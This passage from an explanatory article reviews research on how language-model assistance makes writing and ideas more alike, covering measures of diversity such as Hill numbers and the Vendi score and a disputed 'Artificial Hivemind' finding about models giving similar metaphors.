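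Doshi and Hauser also measured how alike the stories were. They turned each story into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scored its similarity to the average embedding of the other stories in its group from 0 to 100. Access to one idea raised similarity by 0.87 points and access to five raised it by 0.72, which are 10.7% and 8.9% of the 8.1-point range of the unassisted stories' scores. Later papers sometimes misreport the first result as a 10.7% rise in similarity. The unassisted stories averaged about 90, so similarity rose by about 1%.

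Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma. Each writer has a reason to use the AI, but if they all do, the stories become more alike. This could happen on a large scale. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that over a billion people use language models, and that writing, editing and generating ideas is the most common use. But the experiment did not test whether readers mind the similarity. Each evaluator judged six randomly drawn stories one at a time, and none read a long series of AI-assisted stories. The study shows that the stories became more alike, but it is an inference that the public loses something as a result.

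### Later experiments

Other researchers have mostly found convergence too. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants. The work of people with AI help was 0.27 standard deviations more creative than that of people without it, but their ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse. The diversity figure comes from only some of these studies, including Doshi and Hauser's.

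Doshi and Hauser had sent GPT-4 the same prompt for every writer on a given topic, so the convergence may have come from the prompt. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025) tested this by repeating the experiment with story ideas from ten AI personas, such as a technology-loving Caribbean humorist. Among 97 stories, those by writers with access to the ideas were no more alike than those by people working alone. On Doshi and Hauser's measure, the stories written with AI ideas were slightly less alike, but the difference was not statistically significant.

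This result is encouraging, but the evidence for it is weak. Wan and Kalman calculated that their study had only about a 55% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. They also had no group of writers who received ordinary GPT-4 ideas, so the claim that personas made the difference relies on a comparison with someone else's experiment.

Doshi and Hauser's writers could not reword the prompt or discuss the story with the AI. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) let people use GPT-5 mini however they liked. In one trial, 200 people wrote short stories, and in another, 400 wrote pitches for a digital camera. Only half the participants in each trial had the AI. Half of all participants could earn a bonus for originality, and the other half could earn one for technical quality.

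The AI's first full drafts were very similar, and many of the stories began with "I woke up". People's heavy edits restored much of the lost variety, but the final AI-assisted texts were still significantly more alike than the unassisted ones in 19 of 28 comparisons based on embeddings. For the camera pitches, AI users who could earn a bonus for originality wrote more varied texts than those paid for quality on six of seven measures, but for the stories the difference was not significant. Those offered the originality bonus copied less of the AI's text, and their work scored somewhat lower on technical quality. Their texts were still less varied than those of people writing without AI.

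These trials suggest that the convergence is real for current ways of working, but that its size depends on how much people can gain by standing out. A writer competing with thousands of others has more reason to rewrite the AI's draft than someone rushing to finish a product description.

### When similarity costs something

Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, built this difference into a formula. They first compare how alike a model's outputs are with how alike people's are on the same task. The excess, Δ, is zero if the model's outputs are no more alike than people's. If X other people use the same model for the task, each user pays a cost of

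cost = γ × (1 − exp(−XΔ))

where γ is how much being distinctive is worth. Using the model makes sense for an individual as long as the private benefit exceeds this cost. For the traveler who wants a good read, γ is zero, so the cost is zero however many others get the same recommendation. For someone who writes advertising slogans, γ may be most of what the slogan is worth. Azad and Baten estimated Δ at 0.331 for smartphone slogans by GPT-5.4. One other user would then cost a slogan writer about 28% of the value of distinctiveness, and ten others about 96%.

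The second of those figures is doubtful because the formula treats the excess similarity of two slogans as the chance that one spoils the other, and slogans can have similar meanings and still both work. Azad and Baten tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on slogans, short stories and unusual uses for everyday objects. On their main measure, which compares meanings, all three models were less diverse than people on every task, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5's suggested uses for objects such as a shoe or a key were 31% as diverse as people's on the main measure, and 72% as diverse when Azad and Baten counted how often two answers named the same underlying use.

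Less variety doesn't always mean worse results for the person who asked, either. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, studied ideas for products that would cost college students less than $50. A company launching one product can throw away its bad ideas, so it cares about its best idea and hardly at all about the average. The best idea tends to improve as the company collects more ideas, as their average quality rises, and as their quality varies more. This seems to favor variety, since a wider search is more likely to find something exceptional.

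But although the GPT-4 ideas in the study were less diverse than the students', they were seven times as likely to be among the top 10%, as judged by whether potential customers would buy the product. Terwiesch and colleagues also found that newer models gave more diverse ideas, though still less diverse than people's, and that generating 1,000 ideas instead of 100 produced a much wider range. A single company might therefore do very well with a fairly repetitive model. That would change if its competitors asked the same model and launched near-copies of the same product.

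The fourth premise therefore holds only for some uses. It is most plausible for work that has to stand out, and for requests where a single answer leaves out something the user would have preferred. It hardly applies when an answer is for one person's private enjoyment and already suits them.

### Facts that should stay fixed

Even when a question has many good answers, some content may have to be the same in all of them. Dhingra's example is "How should I manage my severe chronic pain?" A good reply describes a range of reasonable treatments, such as medicines and therapy, but the facts about how drugs interact and the warnings against dangerous doses must be the same in every reply.

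Dhingra's framework sorts the aims of a request into four contexts and asks of each whether variation helps.

| Context | Aim | Is variation welcome? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Getting facts and reasoning right | No | The model invents or contradicts facts |
| Interactional | Being useful and interesting to the user | Usually | Answers become repetitive |
| Societal | Representing people fairly | Yes | Some groups disappear or become stereotypes |
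| Safety | Behaving reliably under any prompt | No | The model sometimes gives harmful advice |

The pain question involves the epistemic, interactional and safety contexts at once, so it shouldn't be classified as open or closed as a whole. A single score is suitable for checking whether a stated dose is correct. The four-premise argument applies only to which treatments are presented in the reply and the weight given to each.

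The table simplifies these contexts. Dhingra notes that answers to factual tasks can differ in form, since two programs can be written differently and still produce the same correct result. Usefulness can also require consistency. A user should get replies that fit their stated preferences, and a business may consider it a failure if its chatbot answers the same customer question in two ways. Some factual questions also need more than one answer. For example, a reply to "Who was the President of the United States in 2025?" should say that Joe Biden held the office until January 20 and Donald Trump held it afterward.

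Dhingra acknowledges that the framework reveals conflicts between these aims but provides no way to resolve them. If the patient has a history of addiction, leaving out opioids might be safer, but mentioning them along with the risks might be more useful, and somebody has to decide. The developer also has to decide what counts as another option, because listing ibuprofen under three brand names would make a reply longer without giving the patient any more choice.

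## What makes a set of answers diverse

Measuring how diverse a set of answers is requires first deciding when two answers count as different. Answers can differ in wording, in meaning, or in their use to the person who asked.

### When two answers differ

Wording is the easiest to compare. A common measure, vocabulary diversity, is

d(a, b) = 1 − (number of words in both answers) / (number of words in at least one)

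where a repeated word counts once. "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" share three of their five different words, so the pair scores 0.4. "Time is a river" and "The years flow past like water" share no words and score 1.0, although most readers would call them the same metaphor.

Embeddings come closer to meaning. Embedding diversity is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two answers' embeddings, so it is zero when they point in the same direction. This catches many paraphrases. But answers to the same question also share a topic and a style, and that alone brings their embeddings close together, as Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*

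For NoveltyBench, Zhang and colleagues call two answers functionally equivalent if a user who has seen one would gain nothing from the other. For example, two stories with the same plot but different character names are functionally equivalent. The team labeled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. On the other 100, the classifier matched the human label 79% of the time.

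Their software counts the distinct answers in a sample by sorting them into groups. It takes the answers in order, compares each one with a randomly chosen member of every existing group, and adds it to the first group where the classifier reports a match. An answer with no match starts a new group. The measure distinctₖ is the number of groups among *k* answers.

Although the classifier is right about 79% of single pairs, its errors can distort such a count considerably, because each answer goes through several comparisons. Suppose the classifier got 21% of comparisons wrong at random. Ten answers that were all different would then form about 5.4 groups on average, and ten equivalent answers would form about 2.1. These figures are only a rough guide, because real mistakes are unlikely to be random, but they suggest that the count understates the difference between very varied and very repetitive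 models.

Even with a perfect classifier, the number of groups can be ambiguous. In *Diversity*, a survey of how economists measure diversity, Nehring and Puppe point out that similarity is hardly ever transitive: x can be similar to y, and y to z, without x being similar to z. For example, three holiday suggestions might be hiking in Wales, hiking in Wales with two days on the coast, and a week on the Welsh coast. Someone who has read the mixed suggestion might gain nothing from either of the others, but the hiking and coastal holidays are clearly different. The three suggestions form one group if a chain of matches is enough, but at least two if every member of a group must match every other. NoveltyBench's procedure can produce either count, depending on the order of the answers and which members it chooses at random.

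The order in which a user reads the answers also affects how much each one adds. A one-line summary of a detailed travel guide adds nothing if the user has already read the guide, but the guide may still add a lot if the user reads the summary first.

### How the relevant difference changes with the task

The definition of functional equivalence leaves annotators to decide what a user would gain. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) argue that this gain depends on the task, and they distinguish eight types of task.

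| Type of task | Example | Difference that matters |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | None |
| Several correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | A different correct answer |
| Random choice | Roll a make-believe die | A different option |
| Problem with one solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | A different method |
| Problem with many solutions | Design a comfortable, low-energy room | A different solution or method |
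| Encyclopedia question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | A different factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle | Different creative elements, such as tone or plot |
| Advice or opinion | A good Mother's Day gift | A different view |

A math problem asks for the value of *x* if 2⁸ = 4ˣ. One answer rewrites 4 as 2², another takes logarithms of both sides, and both conclude that *x* is 4. A student might well gain from seeing both methods, but someone who only needs the number would not, so the type of task doesn't completely determine whether a difference in method is useful.

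To check the types against human judgment, Jain and colleagues asked 22 annotators to label 105 pairs of GPT-4o answers as the same or different. Half the annotators judged only whether a user would find the two answers meaningfully different. The other half also saw the definition for the relevant type of task. The two groups' majority verdicts had a correlation of 0.90, so people seem to draw roughly these distinctions without being told to. The study left out problems with one solution because several annotators did not know enough mathematics to follow the answers.

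The next table shows how closely each automatic measure matched the group that had not seen the definitions. The figures are rank correlations, where 1 means identical ordering and 0 means no relation. The judges in the last column are three language models, each given the definition for the relevant type.

| Type of task | Vocabulary | Embedding | Compression | NoveltyBench classifier | Language-model judges |
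|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.90 to 0.94 |
| One correct answer | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Several correct answers | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Problem with many solutions | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.83 to 1.00 |
| Encyclopedia question | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.76 to 0.87 |
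| Creative writing | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.67 to 0.87 |
| Advice or opinion | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 1.00 |

Compression diversity is the size of the two answers when compressed together by a program such as gzip, divided by their original size. Repetitive text compresses well, so similar answers score low. Its correlation was much higher within most types than across all pairs, probably because answer length affects compression and varies by task.

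The judges did best overall, but each type had only 15 pairs, so the perfect scores mean little. The comparison also favored the judges, because two-thirds of the pairs came from prompts that asked GPT-4o for the kind of difference described in the definitions, which the judges then looked for. On creative writing, where the annotators agreed least, the embedding measure beat two of the three judges. A system in ordinary use would also have to identify the type of task by itself. The three commercial models tested could do this for 82% to 86% of prompts, but the two small open models did so for only 46% and 56%.

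### Counting kinds of answer

Once the answers are sorted into kinds, the next step is to measure their diversity with a number. Suppose that out of 100 metaphors about time, 80 compare it to a river and the other 20 each use an image that no other metaphor uses. There are 21 kinds of metaphor, but a reader who sees a few of the 100 metaphors will mostly see rivers.

Ecologists face the same difficulty with a forest in which one species makes up most of the trees. Their usual answer is a family of measures called Hill numbers. If pᵢ is the share of the pool that belongs to kind *i*, the Hill number of order *q* is

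D_q = (Σᵢ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

At order 0, every kind counts equally however rare it is, so the formula just counts the kinds. At order 1 it would divide by zero, but as *q* approaches 1 it approaches

D₁ = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The sum, including its minus sign, is the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how unpredictable a random draw is. At order 2, the formula becomes 1 / Σᵢ pᵢ², where the sum is the probability that two randomly drawn answers are of the same kind. As the order rises, common kinds count for more, and at infinite order only the share of the most common kind matters.

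| Pool of 100 metaphors | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Infinite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 rivers and 20 one-off images | 21 | 3.00 | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| 50 rivers and 50 thieves | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each entry is an effective number, the number of equally common kinds that would be as diverse as the pool. The advantage of effective numbers is that their ratios make sense. If a model gives 100 equally common kinds of answer and an update removes 90 of them, every Hill number falls by 90%. The Shannon entropy falls by only half, and the probability that two random answers differ falls only from 99% to 90%.

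The pool with 80 rivers is more diverse than the evenly split pool at orders 0 and 1, equally diverse at an order of about 1.4, and less diverse at order 2. So a developer can reverse the result by changing the order, and Nehring and Puppe complain that nobody has given a good account of what the order represents or how to choose it.

They suggest a replacement that is easier to interpret. Suppose that a user draws *k* answers at random, putting each one back. The expected number of different kinds seen is

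w_k = Σᵢ (1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k)

With two draws, the expected number of different metaphors is 1.36 for the pool with 80 rivers and 1.50 for the evenly split pool. With four draws it is 1.79 and 1.88, with five it is 1.98 and 1.94, and with ten it is 2.91 and 2.00. The evenly split pool is therefore better for someone who will read up to four metaphors, and the pool with 80 rivers is better for someone who will read more. A developer can decide between them by finding out how many replies people read. NoveltyBench uses ten draws, which suits a fairly patient user.

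The example is close to real data. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 answers from 15 models to a request for a metaphor about time, and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers.

Those labels also show that measured diversity depends on how the answers are grouped. The team merged "fuse" with "candle" and "scroll" with "book", but kept "ocean" and "tide" apart. Other researchers might reasonably have done the reverse. By the team's count, the river metaphors made 49 different points about time, with an effective number of about 15. The pool may therefore offer enough variety to someone who needs something to say about time, even though someone who needs a fresh image will find it repetitive.

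### When answers are partly alike

Hill numbers treat any two kinds as either identical or completely different. Leinster and Cobbold (2012), in *Measuring diversity*, point out the absurd result that six species of barnacle count as being as diverse as six dramatically different species. Similarly, if "time is a stream" and "time is a river" are counted as separate kinds, they are treated as being as different as two unrelated metaphors.

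An older measure, Rao's quadratic entropy, replaces "same or different" with degrees. If dᵢⱼ is the dissimilarity of kinds *i* and *j* on a scale from 0 to 1, it is

Q = Σᵢⱼ pᵢ dᵢⱼ pⱼ

or the average dissimilarity of two randomly drawn answers. It is not an effective number, but 1 / (1 − Q) is.

Leinster and Cobbold turned this idea into a whole family. They start from the similarity Zᵢⱼ of each pair of kinds, where 1 means identical. The ordinariness of kind *i* is its average similarity to a randomly drawn member of the pool:

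(Zp)ᵢ = Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ

A kind is ordinary if it is common or if it resembles others that are. The diversity of order *q* is then

D_q = (Σᵢ pᵢ (Zp)ᵢ^(q − 1))^(1/(1 − q))

At order 2, this equals 1 / (1 − Q). If all distinct kinds are completely dissimilar, the formula gives the Hill numbers again.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, took a different route for machine learning. Their measure needs no sorting into kinds, only a similarity between every two answers. These similarities form a table K with *n* rows and *n* columns for *n* answers. The Vendi score is

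VS = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K/n. Eigenvalues show how the pool is spread over independent directions of variation, and here they always add up to 1. If the answers fall into groups that are identical inside and completely different from each other, the eigenvalues are simply the groups' shares. The Vendi score of the pool with 80 rivers is therefore 3.0, the same as its Hill number of order 1.

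To compare the measures, suppose that a pool of answers contains a river, a stream and a thief in equal numbers, with a similarity of 0.9 between river and stream and 0 between the thief and either. The Hill number of order 1 is 3 if all three count as different and 1.89 if the river and the stream count as identical. Leinster and Cobbold's measure of order 1 gives 1.96 and the Vendi score gives 2.16, both of which are more sensible than 3.

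The two measures can differ more when answers vary in several respects. For example, suppose there are two sets of four stories, and each story is set at sea or in the jungle and is either comic or dark. One set has all four combinations, and the other has two comic sea stories and two dark jungle stories. Two stories have a similarity of 1 if they match in both respects, 0.5 if they match in one, and 0 if they match in neither. The average similarity is 0.5 in both sets, so Rao's measure is the same for both, and Leinster and Cobbold's is 2 for both at every order. The Vendi score is 2.83 for the set with all four combinations and 2 for the other.

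This also happens with real answers. Schaeffer and colleagues compared metaphors on twelve topics. Time was the least diverse topic by the average dissimilarity of a single model's answers, but it was among the two most diverse by two measures that count directions of variation, one of which is closely related to the Vendi score. Most of the answers clustered tightly around the metaphor of a river, while the few exceptions varied in many directions.

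The Vendi score still depends on the similarity values it is given. If these come from embeddings that fail to distinguish a river from a thief, a better formula will not help. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet validated a measure of semantic diversity for large numbers of replies to real open-ended requests.

### Diversity as a collection of attributes

In the account that Nehring and Puppe (2002) set out in *A Theory of Diversity*, a set is diverse because of the attributes that its members have between them. If λ_f is the value of attribute *f*, the diversity of a set S is

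v(S) = Σ λ_f, over every attribute *f* that at least one member of S has

Each attribute counts once, however many members of the set have it. In their example of whales, rhinos and sharks, whales and rhinos share the attribute of being mammals. Suppose this attribute is worth 2, whales and rhinos each have other attributes worth 3, and sharks have attributes worth 5. Each species is worth 5 alone. A whale and a shark together are worth 10, but a whale and a rhino are worth only 8, because being a mammal counts only once. Adding an item to a set therefore never contributes more value than adding the same item to a smaller set inside it.

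The account fits functional equivalence well. A second answer adds the value of whatever attributes it has that the first lacks. This explains why a summary adds nothing to a detailed guide but the guide adds something to the summary.

Any measure built from comparisons of pairs can miss differences between whole sets. Nehring and Puppe describe two sets of four items with four yes-or-no features. In both sets, every two items differ in exactly two features, so Rao's measure and the Vendi score are the same for both sets if similarity depends only on the number of features on which two items match. But in one set all the items lack the same feature, while in the other every feature is present in some items and absent in others. If the items were stories and the missing feature were humor, a reader who wanted a funny story would find one only in the second set.

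The drawback is that somebody has to choose the attributes and decide how much weight to give each. Ten answers allow 1,023 possible attributes, one for every group of answers that might have something in common. In practice, a developer would have to use a short list, such as the price, length and difficulty of a holiday, and could overlook differences that are not on it.

### A paraphrase, a new idea and nonsense

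A useful measure should give little or no credit for a paraphrase, some credit for a rare new idea, and no credit for nonsense. The table shows how the pool with 80 rivers changes when a model adds one more answer.

| Answer added | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 3.00 | 1.56 |
| Paraphrase of the river, recognized as such | 21 | 2.98 | 1.55 |
| Paraphrase of the river, mistaken for a new image | 22 | 3.14 | 1.59 |
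| A new image | 22 | 3.14 | 1.59 |
| A string of random words | 22 | 3.14 | 1.59 |

The last three rows are identical because Hill numbers depend only on how many answers fall into each kind. An unrecognized paraphrase or a string of random words therefore adds as much to the score as a new idea.

Measures based on similarity handle the paraphrase better if the similarity scores are accurate. If the paraphrase has a similarity of 0.9 to the river, the Vendi score rises only from 3.00 to 3.02, and Leinster and Cobbold's measure of order 1 falls slightly, to 2.98. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) lists two relevant requirements from ecology: merging two identical species into one should not change diversity, and diversity should fall when species become more similar. Neither requirement covers what should happen when the pool gains another copy of something it already contains.

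Nehring and Puppe distinguish diversity as richness, which a copy can never reduce, from diversity as heterogeneity, which copies can reduce a great deal. Adding 900 more rivers to the pool leaves the number of kinds at 21 but lowers the Hill number of order 1 from 3.00 to 1.17. Richness seems the better standard for a response set that a user will read in full, since an extra copy wastes some time but removes none of the other answers. Heterogeneity is better for an output distribution, because when the model makes rivers more probable, a user who draws one answer is less likely to get anything else.

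The rare new idea adds less to the measured diversity at higher orders. It raises the count by 1, the order-1 figure by 0.14 and the order-2 figure by 0.03. A high order therefore suits someone who wants to know what a typical user will see, but it is a poor choice for finding out whether a model ever produces anything unusual.

A measure of difference alone cannot exclude nonsense. A hundred strings of random words would have an effective number of 100 at every order if no two were alike. Friedman and Dieng therefore advise using the Vendi score alongside a measure of quality. The attribute account can exclude nonsense by giving its attributes no value, and functional equivalence can exclude it because a user gains nothing from gibberish. Both, however, do so by including a judgment about quality in the definition of difference.

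### Within one answer, across answers and across models

Suppose one model always compares time to a river and another always compares it to a thief. If both models answer equally often, half of their combined answers use each metaphor. The same would be true if each model used each metaphor half the time, but then a person who uses only one of the models would see both metaphors.

Hill numbers of order 1 can separate the two situations. Within-model diversity is the exponential of the models' average Shannon entropy. Between-model diversity is the diversity of the combined pool divided by the within-model diversity.

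| Behavior of the two models | Within models | Between models | Combined pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| One always says river, the other always thief | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Each says river half the time and thief half the time | 2 | 1 | 2 |

According to *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019), only order 1 meets all the usual requirements and splits into independent parts in this way. That is a practical reason to prefer it. *How to partition diversity* (2014) extends the split to measures that take similarity into account.

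Variety within a single answer needs a separate count. If a model gives everyone the same three metaphors, a river, a thief and a fire, the effective number is 1 for whole answers and 3 for metaphors. Among the 750 replies that Schaeffer and colleagues labeled, 132 offered several metaphors, and these came from only five of the 15 models. The effective number of metaphors was 6.23 when every listed metaphor counted, but 1.86 among the 617 replies that committed to one.

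In one prompt that Jain and colleagues used, a parent asks for a single name for an Indian son and says that multiple options cause anxiety. GPT-4o gave one name per reply, Kabir in one and Rohan in another.

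## Do different AI models give the same answers? A disputed measurement

Someone tired of one chatbot's metaphors can ask another, but this helps only if the two models tend to answer differently. In October 2025, Jiang and colleagues reported that each model repeats itself and that models from different companies often give very similar answers. They called this the "Artificial Hivemind".

The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In its announcement, the University of Washington's Allen School (2026) suggested that ten people might write ten different metaphors about time, while ten models might all write similar ones. Jiang and colleagues had not collected any metaphors from people, although the comparison is a natural way to explain their finding.

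In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues published a reanalysis, based partly on answers the original team shared with them. They argue that the published measurements cannot show how much of the similarity comes from models having the same ideas, though they do not claim that models are diverse.

### The original experiment

Jiang and colleagues studied more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail. They had each of the 25 answer 100 questions from Infinity-Chat, 50 times each, and compared the answers by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so a higher figure means that two texts are more alike.

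For each model and question, the team averaged the similarity between all pairs of the model's answers. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. For pairs of answers from different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Pairs of answers to different questions usually scored 0.1 to 0.2, which made the other figures look very high.

The team also pooled all 1,250 answers to each question, picked the 50 most alike, and counted how many models had written them. On average, the 50 came from about eight models. If every model had its own distinct way of answering, they would all have come from one.

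### How similar are two different ideas?

A shared topic and style raise the similarity between two answers to the same question, even when their ideas differ. For pairs of answers to different questions, Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of about 0.11, and only about one pair in 2,000 exceeded 0.8. Any answer that stays on topic, even a very original one, would easily score higher than these pairs.

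They therefore made a fairer comparison, using pairs of answers to the same question that express different ideas, such as one metaphor in which time is a river and another in which it is a thief. For 50 questions, they grouped the answers by their embeddings and took pairs from different groups. Because this uses embeddings both to sort the answers and to score them, they also had a language model, Claude Fable 5, read 100 answers to each of 15 questions and label the main idea of each. The median similarity of different-idea pairs was 0.72 using the embedding groups and 0.70 using the model's labels.

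| Pairs of answers to the same question | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, sorted by embedding | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, labeled by a language model | 54% | 20% |
| All pairs in one of the original tests | 81% | 61% |

A similarity of 0.7 is therefore normal for two answers with nothing in common but the question. This also makes averages hard to interpret, because a small difference in average similarity could reflect a large difference in the number of ideas. Suppose that two answers score 0.85 (an invented figure) if they share an idea and 0.70 if they do not. A model that always had the same idea would average 0.85. A model that alternated between two ideas would average about 0.78, and one with ten equally common ideas would average about 0.72.

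Individual pairs are also hard to judge by their similarity score. On a typical question, a pair that shares an idea scores higher than a pair that doesn't about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### The similarity that remains

The effect is smaller in the fairer comparison, but it remains. The original pairs exceed 0.8 about 1.9 times as often as different-idea pairs sorted by embedding, and 3.1 times as often as those labeled by the language model.

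These figures also allow a rough estimate of how often the models repeated an idea. If 61% of all pairs exceed 0.8 but only 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas do, then about 43% to 52% of all pairs share an idea, assuming every pair that shares one exceeds 0.8. If some don't, the true share is higher.

However, the estimate combines two different sets of answers. The 61% comes from a test in which Jiang and colleagues sampled repeatedly from the same model, using a method called min-p that was meant to increase variety. The different-idea pairs come from a pool of 43 models. Answers from the same model are probably more alike in style, so pairs with different ideas might exceed 0.8 more often than they do in the pool, which would make the estimate too high.

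Schaeffer and colleagues also reproduced Jiang and colleagues' basic measurement, though they interpret it differently. They asked 15 mostly newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for metaphors on twelve topics. The average similarity within a model was 0.805, close to the earlier result, so there is no sign that newer models have fixed the problem.

The finding that eight models wrote the 50 most similar answers is harder to interpret. If the models were interchangeable, 50 answers drawn at random from the 1,250 would come from about 22 of the 25 models. Eight is therefore closer to what fully distinct models would produce than to what interchangeable ones would. But the 50 most similar answers were not drawn at random, and nobody has worked out how many models to expect if 25 varied writers answered the same question.

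### One river, not two clusters

The best-known figure in the original paper shows answers to the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time" as dots on a flat map. Jiang and colleagues described the dots as forming "just two primary clusters", one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers.

An embedding has far more than two dimensions, so a flat map leaves most of them out. In Schaeffer and colleagues' sample, such a map captured only 25% to 41% of the variation in the embeddings, depending on the topic and the embedding model. When they applied three clustering methods without flattening the data first, they usually found many more than two clusters, although very coarse settings could produce two.

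The number of clusters depends so much on the method that reading the metaphors is more informative. The language model recorded everything each answer compared time to, so one answer can count toward several rows below.

| | Schaeffer and colleagues' sample | Original team's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 15 | 43 |
| Answers | 750 | 2,150 |
| Compare time to a river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Compare time to a thief | 16.4% | 4.5% |
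| Compare time to weaving or a weaver | 13.6% | 3.3% |
| Different comparisons in total | 37 | 144 |

One metaphor dominates, followed by many rare ones, and weaving is not the second most common in either set. The original team shared only part of its data, so the 43 models are not the 25 behind the picture, and this is not quite a direct test of it. Still, the "two clusters" description does not fit the labeled answers.

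The correction does not make the models look more original. A reader sees less variety when 90% of answers mention a river than when half mention rivers and half mention weavers. The long list of rare metaphors is also weaker evidence of originality than it seems, because one model that answered with brainstorming lists supplied 66 of the 144 comparisons that only one model used. Among the answers in Schaeffer and colleagues' sample that offered just one metaphor, 85% used a river and 5% used a thief, the next most common choice.

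Time was a favorable example for the original argument because it was the least diverse of the twelve topics, measured by average similarity within a model. When the language model labeled ideas for all twelve, the most common idea accounted for 68% of the answers about time but only 23% of those about nature. The river metaphor is real evidence of repetition, but models are not equally repetitive on every topic.

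### Changing the request

Jiang and colleagues tested whether min-p, a sampling method, could make the answers more varied. Most pairs of answers remained very similar, and the team concluded that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level". Schaeffer and colleagues object that one sampling method's failure is weak evidence about other ways of using a finished model. They also argue that nobody had shown that min-p increases variety, and that Jiang's team never tested a change to training.

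They then tried the simpler approach of rewording the request. They wrote five alternatives to "Write a metaphor about time" and used them with the same 12 topics and 15 models. One asked for a "creative" metaphor. Another told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, and a third told it to consider what most language models would write and then do something else.

All five increased the variety of the embeddings, and the poet instruction had the largest effect. It raised the effective rank of all the models' pooled answers from 44 to 120. Effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions in which the embeddings vary. Longer answers cannot explain the increase, because the poet instruction produced the shortest ones.

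When the language model labeled each answer's main idea, the effective number of ideas per topic was 3.3 for the plain request and 4.0 for the poet instruction, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A model might express the same river metaphor in much more varied language, which would spread out the embeddings without giving the user a new metaphor.

But the count of ideas may have missed a gain. It included only ideas that appeared in at least ten of the 100 answers sampled for each topic and wording, so it would overlook a shift toward many rare ideas. Two other results are consistent with such a shift. The share of answers that the labeling left unclassified rose from 20% to 39–45% under the strongest rewordings, and the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the classified answers. Unclassified answers could also be vague or confused, however, and nobody rated the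 quality of the metaphors. The experiment shows that a simple change in wording can move the measure that Jiang and colleagues used, but not whether users would get more good ideas.

Jiang and colleagues revised their paper on October 6, 2026, a week after the reanalysis, though the timing does not establish why they revised it. In the 2025 version, they described two clusters, called the comparison with unrelated answers "a baseline", and looked to training for a remedy. The revised version is more cautious on all three points, although its abstract still reports a "pronounced" hivemind effect.

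### What people would have written

People have compared time to a river since at least the Greek philosopher Heraclitus. A model that keeps doing so may have collapsed onto one of many good answers, or it may be writing what most people would write. Researchers could find out by giving people the same request and labeling their metaphors in the same way. If 85 out of 100 people also chose a river, the models in Schaeffer and colleagues' sample would be about as repetitive as the public, but if only 30 did, the models would be much less varied than the public.

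Such a comparison is hard to run now that people can paste a request into a chatbot. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small one, with three prompts and paid online participants, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Other researchers have compared models with people on different tasks. *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) reports the results of giving three standard creativity tests to 102 people and seven language models from different companies. The researchers joined each participant's answers into one text, embedded the texts, and measured the average dissimilarity between the embeddings.

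| Test | Between models | Between people |
|---|---|---|
| Creative uses for an everyday object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| A chain of words, each suggested by the last | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Ten words as unrelated as possible | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The ten-word test is the fairest of the three, because everyone's answer has the same form and almost the same length. The gap is smaller on this test but still clear. For the everyday objects, the gap also remained when Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word answers. Because they worried that participants might have used chatbots, they also compared their results with answers that other researchers had collected in person before chatbots became common. The variety among people was broadly similar in both sets.

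They also tried instructions meant to make the models more creative. The strongest, which asked for bold and original answers and promised $200 for the highest score, raised dissimilarity on the everyday-objects test from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the human figure. But an instruction to be as bland and unoriginal as possible also raised it, to 0.492, nearly as much as a mild request for creativity did. If measured variety rises after the wording changes, that is therefore weak evidence that the model has become more inventive.

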